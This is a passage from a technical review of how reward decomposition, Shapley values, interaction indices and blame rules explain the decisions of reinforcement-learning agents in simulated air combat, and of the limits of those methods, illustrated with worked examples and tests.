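$$Q(s,a)=Q_{\text{aim}}(s,a)+Q_{\text{position}}(s,a)+Q_{\text{distance}}(s,a)$$

The three forecasts therefore add up to the value of the action. They are the Shapley values of a game in which the players are the three parts of the reward and the value of a coalition is the sum of its members' forecasts. Each part adds its own forecast to any coalition it joins, so that forecast is its Shapley value. This holds only while the policy stays fixed, because an agent retrained without the distance reward would fly differently and collect different amounts of the other two.

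### Why the largest part may not explain the choice

In one recorded state, the opponent was ahead and within firing range, and the agent slowed down and turned right. The forecasts for aim and position were larger than the one for distance, so Saldiran and colleagues concluded that the agent chose this action to point at its opponent and stay behind it. But they were surprised that the forecasts for the other actions were almost the same, because speeding up while turning right would have put the agent in front of its opponent.

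When the forecasts are this close, the size of a part says little about why one action beat another. The differences between actions are what count, as in these invented figures:

| | Aim | Position | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down and turn right | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| Speed up and turn right | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Aim is the largest part of both totals, but it did not affect the choice between them. The agent slowed down because the gain in position outweighed the loss in distance.

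The same problem affects the study's maps of tactics. The forecasts changed abruptly from one moment to the next, which made them hard to follow during a fight, so Saldiran and colleagues divided all possible situations into four regions:

| Region | Where the agent points | Where the opponent points | Largest part of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Within 45° of the opponent | Within 45° of the agent | Aim |
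| Offensive | Within 90° of the opponent, but not head-on | Any direction | Aim |
| Defensive | More than 90° away | Within 90° of the agent | Aim |
| Neutral | More than 90° away | More than 90° away | Position |

The last column gives the results for one of four quadrants, with the aircraft 2,000 metres apart. Saldiran and colleagues read these results as a guide to the agent's priorities. They suggest that a human operator on the defensive would probably try to get behind the opponent, whereas this agent seems to favour turning to face it.

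However, some of the pattern follows from the geometry. In a head-on pass, the agent is pointing at its opponent but is far from the opponent's tail, so it starts with a high aim reward and a low position reward. In the neutral region, it is behind the opponent and facing away, so it starts with a low aim reward and a high position reward. An agent with no preference between the two rewards could produce the same entries. The defensive result is more informative because both rewards start low.

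### What the mirrored fights revealed

Comparing mirror-image situations gave stronger results. The agent's inputs describe only the relative position and direction of the two aircraft, so a good policy should treat an opponent on the left like one on the right. The forecasts didn't have this symmetry. In the neutral region, position was the largest part of the forecast on both sides, but the proportions differed. On colour-coded maps, the differences shrank as the aircraft got closer.

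Saldiran and colleagues then ran two mirrored fights in which the agent started 1,000 metres from an opponent that flew straight. In the first, the agent turned sharply left and closed in. In the second, it turned sharply right but never got close. Twenty seconds into the second fight, slowing down had the highest total, mainly because of position, while the distance forecast alone favoured speeding up and turning left.

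Reward decomposition helps to locate the fault by showing which two rewards were in conflict when the agent slowed down, and a developer could start there. The study's claim that nobody could have investigated the fault without decomposition is too strong, because the two flight paths already show that something is wrong, and the group had earlier found uneven performance from symmetrical starts just by flying them.

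The explanation is faithful to how the agent chooses its action, because the agent bases that choice on the sum of the three forecasts. The effect of deleting one forecast can therefore be worked out exactly from their values. The study offers only limited evidence that the forecasts are accurate. The distance forecast fell in the second fight as the agent failed to close in, but the study doesn't systematically compare the forecasts with the rewards the aircraft later collected.

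It also didn't test the explanations on pilots, and the "human operator" in its comparisons is hypothetical. Saldiran and colleagues cite experiments with simpler games in which decomposed rewards helped people understand an agent. In those experiments, people also found the explanations harder to follow in video than in still images, which is a concern for using them in a dogfight.

### From purposes to teammates

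Reward decomposition explains an action by the rewards the agent expected from it. In the pincer, it might show that the left aircraft turned inwards because its networks predicted a kill. It would not show whether that prediction depended on the right aircraft, since a reward for kills has no separate part for each teammate. The opponent's position and the right aircraft's turn both contribute to a single predicted value.

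Weinberg argues that reward decomposition does not extend naturally to teams with a collective reward. Another obstacle is that the method suits agents that choose actions by comparing forecasts, as Saldiran and colleagues' agent does. Many air combat teams instead use separate policy networks to choose actions, and splitting their critic's forecast into parts would not explain those choices.

*MIXTAPE* is an open-source tool for training teams of agents and reviewing their behaviour, aimed at tactical planners as well as developers. Kitware, a US software company, built it with Penn State University under an Army programme. Its charts track each part of the reward through an episode and can show, for instance, when agents put reaching an objective ahead of fighting. It can also represent a policy as a diagram of states and transitions, and it groups agents by the activity inside their neural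 networks to find moments when they coordinate.

Similar activity is weak evidence that one agent influenced another. Two aircraft reacting to the same opponent could look coordinated even if neither received data about the other. MIXTAPE's main test bed is the strategy game StarCraft II, with some maps based on real terrain, so it has no record in air combat yet. Kitware describes user studies as part of the development process but gives no results from them.

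Reward decomposition and Shapley values can also work together. Under the additivity axiom, an aircraft's score for the total reward is the sum of its scores for the parts. Suppose that in the pincer a kill earns 1 point and losing an aircraft costs 1 point. The kill probabilities are the same as before. The expected number of losses is 0.10 if neither aircraft turns inwards, 0.20 if only the left one does, 0.15 if only the right one does, and 0.15 if both do. The Shapley values are:

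| | Left turn | Right turn | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.50 |
| Losses | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Total | 0.175 | 0.275 | 0.45 |

The table gives both the purpose and the aircraft responsible. The left turn contributed slightly less to the kill than the right turn and added some risk. The right turn scores zero for losses because it adds 0.05 to expected losses when counted first and removes 0.05 when counted second. This calculation requires rollouts for all four combinations of turns, but no changes to how the agents learn.

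### Shapley values for a camera image

The most detailed use of Shapley values in this area concerns a quadcopter that hunts another drone. Researchers trained it in AirSim, a simulator for autonomous vehicles, to reach a stationary target 8 metres away. It could fly forward, turn left or turn right. Its only input was a depth image of 256 by 144 pixels, in which nearer objects look darker. When the quadcopter came within a metre of the edge of its permitted area, the simulator drew a grid over the image as a warning.

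The players in this game are the image's 36,864 pixels, which share the credit for the predicted value of each action. Computing exact Shapley values for so many players is infeasible, so the researchers used SHAP's Deep Explainer. It compares the image with a set of background images and passes the difference in output back through the network's layers to the pixels. Explaining 25 images took about 11 seconds.

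The heat maps look sensible. When the target was straight ahead, the network chose to fly forward, and the pixels on and around the target had high scores. When the warning grid appeared with a tree to the right, the quadcopter turned left, and both the grid and the tree stood out.

These maps mostly show absolute values, which makes them hard to interpret. The warning grid scored highly for the action "fly forward", but an absolute value can't show whether the grid made flying forward more or less attractive. Other maps show signed values, but they highlight only extreme pixels, with a cut-off of three standard deviations for one image and five for the other two.

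The examples were recorded during training, when the quadcopter sometimes acted at random to explore. The scores describe the trained network's forecasts, but a recorded action may not be the one the network rated highest. The researchers mention this as a possible source of inaccurate explanations.

The study also compared the scores with saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would affect the output most. Highlighting similar regions doesn't prove that either method is right. AirSim would allow a more direct test, since an analyst could render the same scene without the target and check whether the value of flying forward drops as the scores predict. The study reports no such test and none with human users, so its claim to make the system more trustworthy rests on how plausible the maps look.

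### Scoring the inputs at key moments

*Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle collaborative interpretable method for intelligent air combat* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values in a setting closer to team tactics, where crewed aircraft fly with uncrewed ones. The method is meant to help the pilots understand what the uncrewed aircraft base their decisions on.

Their method first divides the flight path into ten types of manoeuvre, including climbs, barrel rolls and combat turns, based on changes in speed, direction and altitude. A dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities evolve over time, then infers the intent behind the decisions and picks out the key moments. The method calculates Shapley values only at those moments, which saves computation and spares the pilot from reading scores for routine flying. However, if the network misses a decisive turn, that turn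 gets no scores.

The players are the variables that describe the state, so the scores don't measure what a crewed teammate contributed to the result.

Xiong and colleagues also checked their results in simulation by removing inputs. They report that the policy performed as well with the rebuilt set of inputs and was easier to interpret. This is the closest the published work on air combat comes to a faithfulness test, but it has two weaknesses. First, a network with fewer inputs normally has to be retrained, and the test then applies to a different policy from the one the scores describe. Second, removing a redundant input can leave performance unchanged even if the original policy relied on it. In the earlier radar example, a retrained aircraft could fire just as well from the datalink track alone, although the original policy read only the radar.

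Other work on air combat and air defence explains agents' decisions without Shapley values. One group trained a fighter jet agent to make engagement decisions and explained them by comparing factual scenarios with counterfactual ones. *基于可解释分层强化学习的防空反导策略优化* (Liu, Yang and Huang, 2026) applies Grad-CAM and LIME to ground-based air and missile defence and feeds the explanations back into training. Grad-CAM uses gradients to mark influential parts of the input, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single decision. The system intercepted more targets and used ammunition better than the alternatives tested, but this doesn't show that the explanations were correct.

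### No published scores for the aircraft

The main studies differ in what they explain and how they check it:

| | Agents | What shares the credit | What it explains | Check on the explanation | Test with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saldiran and colleagues | One aircraft against one | Three types of reward | The value of each action | Informal, in simulated fights | None reported |
| Counter-drone quadcopter | One drone against a stationary target | 36,864 pixels | The value of each action | Comparison with saliency maps | None reported |
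| Xiong and colleagues | Crewed and uncrewed aircraft | State variables | Decisions at key moments | Simulations with inputs removed | None mentioned in the abstract |
| Kitware | Teams in StarCraft II | Types of reward | Behaviour during an episode | None reported | Planned, no results given |

None of them divides the credit among the aircraft themselves. The Shapley values for whole agents described earlier were computed for predators, apple harvesters, mobile networks and teams of language models. Applying them to air combat is so far a proposal, unless the scenarios in Selmonaj and Antonucci's review include such scores.

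Explanation is also a minor theme in air combat research as a whole. Pierron and Lahire compare 22 studies by type of mission, algorithm, simulator, radar model and availability of code, but not by whether anyone explained the resulting policies. The limitations they collect from the literature concern sensors, variety of scenarios, communication and computing power. They do call some designs interpretable, such as a Lockheed Martin agent, built for a DARPA competition, that switches between aggressive, conservative and position-holding policies. The active policy shows an observer what the aircraft is doing, but not why the network that selects policies switched to it.

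Limited access to code makes this gap harder for outsiders to close. An analyst needs the simulator and the trained policies to replace an aircraft's policy and rerun the fight. Of the 22 studies in the survey, ten include teams of aircraft, and only four of those have public code. One of the four codebases is an earlier version of the two-dimensional simulator by Selmonaj and colleagues.

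## Whether the axioms make an explanation faithful

If someone calculates Shapley values for an air combat team, the formula guarantees that the scores satisfy the axioms. A faithful explanation must also correctly predict what would change under a stated intervention. Two small invented games show that scores can satisfy every axiom and still fail to predict this correctly.

### Two games with the same scores

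Suppose two aircraft can each approach an opponent, and $v$ is 1 if the opponent turns away and 0 if it flies on. The opponent turns away if at least one aircraft approaches in the either-or game, but only if both do in the both-needed game.

| | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Shapley values | Change if one leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
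| Both-needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |

In both games, each aircraft adds 1 in one order of entry and 0 in the other, so every score is 0.5. But removing one aircraft changes nothing in the either-or game, while in the both-needed game the opponent no longer turns. An analyst can't predict from the scores alone which will happen.

The pair's coefficient from the unanimity games, also called the interaction term, separates them:

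$$I=v(12)-v(1)-v(2)+v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction $I$ is −1 in the either-or game, where the aircraft duplicate each other, and +1 in the both-needed game, where they depend on each other. With two aircraft, we can use $I$ to recover all the information the scores leave out. Aircraft $i$ adds $\phi_i-I/2$ when it enters first and $\phi_i+I/2$ when it enters second. In the pincer, for example, the left turn had a score of 0.225 and the interaction was 0.35, so the left turn added 0.05 when it entered first and 0.40 when it entered second.

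Different axioms wouldn't solve the problem, because any rule that gives each aircraft a single score has to discard information. A game with four aircraft has 15 non-empty coalitions, each with its own value, and the rule reduces those 15 values to four scores.

### Interaction indices and residuals

In a larger team, the interaction between two aircraft can depend on who else is present. The Shapley interaction index averages it over all coalitions of the others:

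$$I_{ij}=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\left[v(C\cup\{i,j\})-v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C\cup\{j\})+v(C)\right]$$

In the three-aircraft example with deletion, the shooter and the sensor have an interaction of 0.30 without the decoy and 0.40 with it, so their index is 0.35. The index is 0.25 for the shooter and the decoy, and 0.05 for the sensor and the decoy.

This average can hide as much as the scores do. Suppose any two of three aircraft can make the opponent turn, but one alone cannot. Two aircraft then have an interaction of +1 if the third is absent and −1 if it is present, so every pair has an index of zero. Each aircraft scores 1/3. The scores and pair indices are the same for a team in which each aircraft adds 1/3 to the probability of a turn, regardless of which others are present. Only an index for the whole trio distinguishes the two teams, yet removing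 one aircraft has no effect on the first and reduces the second's probability of a turn from 1 to 2/3.

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar et al., 2021) proposes a different measure. For each aircraft $i$, the method looks for a game in which adding $i$ changes the value exactly as it does in $v$, while adding any other aircraft changes nothing. Such a game exists only if $i$ adds the same amount to every coalition. Otherwise, the method uses the closest game by least squares. The full team's value in that game is $i$'s Shapley value, and the residual is the remaining mismatch.

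A residual of zero therefore means that the score describes the aircraft's contribution to every coalition. The residual would be nonzero for the team that needs any two of its three aircraft, because each aircraft adds 0 with no teammates, 1 with one and 0 with two. But the overall size of the residual doesn't show what kind of interaction is present. It is 0.5 in both the either-or game and the both-needed game, and only the signs of its individual entries differ.

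Neither measure needs extra coalitions if the analyst already runs them all, but interactions are harder to estimate precisely. With two aircraft and evenly matched fights, a standard error of 0.02 takes 2,500 rollouts for the scores and 10,000 for the interaction term. There are also more results to report, since ten aircraft have 45 pairs and the 27 inputs of the AC1 fight policy have 351. For three or four aircraft, it may be simplest to publish the 8 or 16 coalition values, since readers can calculate the scores, the interactions and the effect of every removal from them.

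### Which axioms an explanation needs

Efficiency and symmetry alone fix each aircraft's score at 0.5 in both two-aircraft games, because two equally useful aircraft must split a total of 1. But the effects of removing each aircraft separately add up to 0 in the either-or game and 2 in the both-needed game, so scores that must add up to 1 can't match them.

Symmetry is harder to give up, since an explanation shouldn't depend on which aircraft the analyst lists first. But $v$ may omit what distinguishes the aircraft. Suppose that in the either-or game the left aircraft arrives 20 seconds before the right one, and the opponent turns at once. Most observers would credit the left aircraft. The right one still scores 0.5, because without the left aircraft it would have made the opponent turn a little later. If $v$ instead records whether the opponent turns within ten seconds, the right aircraft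 becomes a null player and scores zero. The score of 0.5 was therefore a fault in the choice of $v$ rather than in the symmetry axiom.

An explanation also needs the null player axiom, or it could predict effects that don't exist. But the converse of the axiom doesn't hold, so it is a mistake to conclude that a player with a score of zero has no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from medicine, where researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria for cancer trials had no effect on the results.

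Additivity makes it easy to average scores over many fights, but it doesn't make the scores more faithful. Suppose that in half of 1,000 engagements either aircraft can win alone, and in the other half both are needed. Each aircraft's average score is 0.5, and removing one aircraft does lower the average result by 0.5. But removing one lowers the result by 0 in every fight of the first kind and by 1 in every fight of the second, so 0.5 is the wrong prediction for each individual fight.

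### Blame and what an agent could have changed

Triantafyllou and colleagues test the axioms on a different use, assigning blame. As before, the value of a group $S$, $\Delta_S$, is the improvement its members could have made by switching to their best policies. By Young's theorem, the Shapley value is again the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, but it lacks two other properties that people might expect of blame.

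One is rationality, which requires that no group gets more blame than the improvement it could have made:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\le\Delta_S\quad\text{for every group } S$$

where $\beta_i$ is agent $i$'s blame. The both-needed game violates this. If a team fails because two aircraft would both have had to fly differently, neither could have improved the result alone, yet each gets half of the blame. Someone who reads that half as a forecast would expect retraining one aircraft to help, and it wouldn't.

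The other is performance monotonicity, the property from earlier that helping the team never raises an agent's blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove with a small example that no rule can combine it with efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom. Two agents each choose action 0, 1 or 2, and the team's reward is:

| | Agent 2 takes 0 | Agent 2 takes 1 | Agent 2 takes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
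| Agent 1 takes 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 takes 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

At first, both agents take action 0 and the team falls 2 short of the best result. Either agent could have fixed this alone by taking action 2, so they share the blame equally and each gets 1. Now suppose agent 1 takes action 1 instead. The reward rises to 0.9 and the shortfall drops to 1.1. But agent 2 can no longer improve anything, so it becomes a null player, and agent 1's blame rises from 1 to the entire 1.1 because it chose a better action.

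Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule called average participation. For each group of agents, it divides the group's possible improvement equally among the members who are pivotal, meaning that they add something to at least one group. It then averages over all $2^n-1$ non-empty groups:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^n-1}\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\Delta_S}{\text{number of pivotal agents in } S}$$

for every pivotal agent, and zero for the others. In the example, agent 1's blame starts at 1 and falls to about 0.73 after its improvement. The rule guarantees performance monotonicity only if the change of policy leaves the same agents pivotal, which isn't the case here, but the blame moves in the right direction anyway.

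The rules they compare treat the two-aircraft games quite differently. Here the team falls short by 1, and the scores are the blame for each agent:

| Rule | Either could have fixed it | Both would have had to change |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Improvement each agent could make alone | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Largest total blame that satisfies rationality | Any split of 1 | 0 and 0 |
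| Average participation | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.17 and 0.17 |

Average participation distinguishes the two cases, but it leaves two thirds of the blame unassigned when both agents would have had to change. It also violates rationality in that case, though by less than the Shapley value does.

Simulations gave similar results. Four agents each chose between two levels of a graph. All four chose the same level, and the team could succeed only if at least k of them switched, with k ranging from one to four across versions of the task. The total Shapley blame was the same in every version. Average participation assigned less blame as k increased. Blame based on individual improvement was zero for every agent when k was two or more.

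In a gridworld, one agent could overrule another for a penalty, and it decided when to do so based on an assumption about the other agent's policy. The first agent's blame was lowest when this assumption was correct if blame was measured by average participation or individual improvement, but not if it was measured by Shapley value.

For explaining a finished team, rationality is the more important of the two properties because it limits what we can infer from a score about changing an agent. The improvement each agent could make alone shows the effect of such a change most directly, even though these improvements don't sum to a meaningful total.

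### When a score is no better than a guess

Bilodeau and colleagues study the same weakness in feature scores. Suppose a policy's decision to turn depends only on the range to the opponent, which is now 3 km. The table shows the turn probabilities of two invented policies at five equally common ranges.

| Range | 1 km | 2 km | 3 km | 4 km | 5 km | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
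| Policy B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With a single feature, the Shapley value is the current output minus the average, so range scores 0.2 for both policies. But if the opponent comes 1 km closer, policy A becomes more likely to turn and policy B less likely, so the positive score doesn't show which way the probability would move.

The theorem in Bilodeau and colleagues generalizes this. An analyst sees only the scores and has to decide between two descriptions of how the output changes near the current observation, such as "it rises" and "it falls". Let specificity be the chance of choosing the first description when it is true, and sensitivity the chance of choosing the second when that one is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

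$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The proof builds a model with any desired behaviour near the observation, then adjusts the model's outputs far from it to give the score any desired value.

The theorem covers scoring methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness, the efficiency axiom applied to features, means that the scores add up to the current output minus the average. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values with marginal replacement have both properties. Conditional replacement can violate linearity when features depend on each other, as it did when it gave credit to the unused datalink track. When features are independent, the two kinds of replacement agree, so the theorem applies to both.

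The theorem also makes two assumptions about the setting. The feature has to vary continuously around its current value, with some of the comparison data outside the interval the analyst asks about, and the possible models have to include ones with the behaviour in question near that value and simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ranges and bearings are continuous and ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, so the theorem is relevant to fight policies. It doesn't directly cover games among aircraft, which are either present or absent, but the either-or and both-needed games lead to the same conclusion there.

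The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so it doesn't show how often scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction in which the output changed, or whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test, as did integrated gradients, a related method that adds up the network's gradients along a path from a baseline input.

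Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though on images no method clearly beat guessing. None of the networks was a reinforcement learning policy, but a list of 27 flight measurements is more like a row of tabular data than a photograph, so the tabular results are a reason to be wary of using SHAP to predict how an air combat policy responds to small changes.

### When an irrelevant feature comes first

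A second line of criticism uses logic. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) look for sets of features whose current values guarantee a decision, whatever values the other features take. Every feature in a set must be necessary for that guarantee. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets, and irrelevant otherwise.

Their main example has four features that are each 0 or 1, and it translates easily to air combat. Suppose an aircraft fires only if no teammate is in the line of fire and exactly one of three opponents is in range. At the moment, no teammate is in the way and no opponent is in range, so it holds its fire. The three opponents' positions guarantee this decision. The teammate's position is irrelevant, because the aircraft wouldn't fire at empty sky whether or not a teammate was in the way. With all 16 combinations equally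 likely, the Shapley values are:

| Feature | Relevant? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No teammate in the line of fire | No | 0.172 |
| First opponent out of range | Yes | −0.120 |
| Second opponent out of range | Yes | −0.120 |
| Third opponent out of range | Yes | −0.120 |

The irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute terms. When the other features are unknown, learning that no teammate is in the way doubles the probability of firing from 3/16 to 3/8, and this increase is included in the feature's Shapley value. The feature isn't a null player, since it would affect the decision if exactly one opponent were in range. All four features are independent, so choosing between marginal and conditional replacement wouldn't change the scores.

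A clear line of fire does make firing more likely in general, and one could defend the score on that ground. Marques-Silva and Huang don't accept a score's sign as an excuse, which is reasonable if the question is what would have changed this decision. An analyst who sorted the features by absolute score would check the teammate's position first and learn nothing about why the aircraft held its fire.

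To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, with every possible input:

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all function–input pairs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4% |
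| An irrelevant feature outranks all others | 1.90% | 0.2% |

The share of functions affected overstates how often the problem arises for a single decision. Wrong rankings occurred in about one case in ten, and the extreme case in the firing example was rare. These figures also give equal weight to every function and every input, unlike an analysis of a trained policy on recorded flights. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones for functions with any number of yes-or-no features, but it does not show how often this happens.

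The problem also arises when outputs aren't yes-or-no. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a function that equals 1 whenever its first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second. At the point being explained, both features are 1. Only the first matters there, but it scores zero, because learning it first raises the expected output by 0.25 and learning it second lowers it by 0.25. The second feature scores 0.25, although changing it alone would have no effect. The paper also constructs continuous functions with the same fault.

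### A different game or a narrower question

*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the misleading scores solely to the characteristic function, not to Shapley's formula, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes several replacements for that function. In the version Létoffé and colleagues describe, $v(C)$ is 1 if the current values of the features in $C$ guarantee the decision, and 0 otherwise. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

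In the firing example, only sets that contain all three opponents guarantee that the aircraft holds its fire, so each opponent scores 1/3 and the teammate scores zero. The method also needs no numerical scale for the output because it only checks whether the decision stays the same, which suits the AC1 policy's unordered actions. For a continuous output such as a firing probability, the analyst chooses how large a change counts.

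However, these are still Shapley values, so they can't distinguish the two games from the start of this section. Two features score 0.5 each whether either one alone guarantees the decision or the decision needs both.

A guarantee is also a very strict standard, because one combination of the other features is enough to break it, however rare that combination is. With 27 continuous inputs, an action might have no guarantee until almost all of them are fixed, and the scores would then be nearly equal. Létoffé and colleagues note that checking guarantees is too slow for complex models, so their software, nuSHAP, can check them against a sample of inputs instead.

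In a sample where the radar and datalink tracks always agree, either track alone appears to guarantee the shot, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5 even though the policy reads only the radar.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a narrower question instead of a better score. An analyst who wants to know whether the aircraft would still turn if the opponent were 1 km farther away can give the policy that observation and look. For very small changes, they prove that the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger ones, the analyst can try many values. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the analyst wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random trials, there are no false alarms, and the chance of detecting the change is at least

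$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

In their example with ten features varied together, about 20,000 evaluations detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time. A small policy network can run that many in seconds. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with how many features the analyst varies together, so the method works for specific questions but not for searching all 27 inputs at once.

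For questions about an outcome, each trial takes many rollouts, but answering a narrow question still takes far fewer rollouts than computing a full set of Shapley values. Finding the effect of removing one aircraft only requires comparing the full team with the team without it. But the analyst has to know what to ask. Shapley values may still help pick out candidates for the analyst to test directly.

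### Tests that a simulator allows

The most controlled test is to build in a cause and see whether the method finds it. An analyst could script an opponent to turn away if either aircraft comes within 5 km, then change the script so that the opponent turns away only if both do. A faithful explanation would predict the effect of removing an aircraft in each version. Shapley values would pass this test only with the interaction term added. To test feature explanations, the analyst could insert a rule into a fight policy, such as breaking left whenever the datalink reports an opponent within 3 km.

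Some published tests come close, such as Heuillet and colleagues' test with predators of different speeds and Ruggeri and colleagues' test with antennas serving different numbers of users. In Shah's test, the planted failure happened only if two steps both went wrong. If either step alone had been enough to cause the failure, with the same total effect, the correct scores would have been the same. The test therefore shows that the method finds the right steps, but not that it describes how they combine.

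Another test removes players in the order of their scores and records the result after each removal. With two, one and no aircraft left, the results are 1, 1 and 0 in the either-or game and 1, 0 and 0 in the both-needed game, so this test shows a difference that the scores don't. The best evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who calculated scores for language-model agents on 100 tasks and tested the resulting changes on 200 others. In the office tasks, removing the agent ranked first for removal raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points and reduced the amount of text used by 26.5%. In the document research tasks, the first removal lowered the success rate. These rankings came from leave-one-out scores, so they are weaker evidence about Shapley values.

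A ranking that passes such a test for one outcome may fail for another. When Lu and colleagues examined a team of medical agents, the ranking by contribution to correct diagnoses was almost the reverse of the ranking by contribution to ethical reasoning. In an air combat team, the rankings by contribution to kills and to losses could differ in the same way.

An analyst can test a claim about a single decision by replaying the engagement with only that action changed, writing down the predicted effect before running the rollouts. In the pincer, holding the left aircraft on course lowers the kill probability by 0.40, far more than its score of 0.225 would suggest if read as a prediction. The replay needs new random numbers or a similar state from another fight, because comparing scores with the rollouts that produced them only checks the arithmetic.

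Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments are the closest published equivalent for features, and SHAP did poorly in them. Triantafyllou and colleagues replayed single actions in their hospital simulation, but they did this to calculate effects rather than to test scores against them. None of the air combat studies described earlier reports such a test.

The analyst can also repeat the calculation with several reference policies. If the sensor ranks first whether absent aircraft are removed, scripted or flying straight, its ranking doesn't depend on one choice of reference. If the ranking changes, each ranking applies only to the intervention that produced it. Lu and colleagues measured how evenly the scores were spread over the agents, from 0 when one agent has all the credit to 1 when all have equal amounts. In the Minecraft tasks, teams with an orchestrator had values of 0.58 and 0.60 when the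 researchers removed agents, but 0.93 and 0.82 when they replaced the agents' models, so the same teams looked much more dependent on a few members in the first test.

The remaining test is whether the scores help people predict what the aircraft will do. Analysts could watch recorded engagements, with or without the scores, and estimate how the result would change if a given aircraft were missing. If the engagements were split evenly between either-or and both-needed games, analysts relying only on the scores would be right about half the time.

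No published study has run this experiment with aircraft. Lu and colleagues had language models make the same kind of prediction, and the results give some idea of how hard the task is without scores. For teams that communicated only through an orchestrator, all four models put the smaller teams in roughly the right order, but their predicted success rates were less accurate than using one average for every team. An experiment with human analysts should include a third group that sees the full table of coalition values. If that group predicts better than the group with the scores, analysts studying a small team would do better to use the table instead of the Shapley values.
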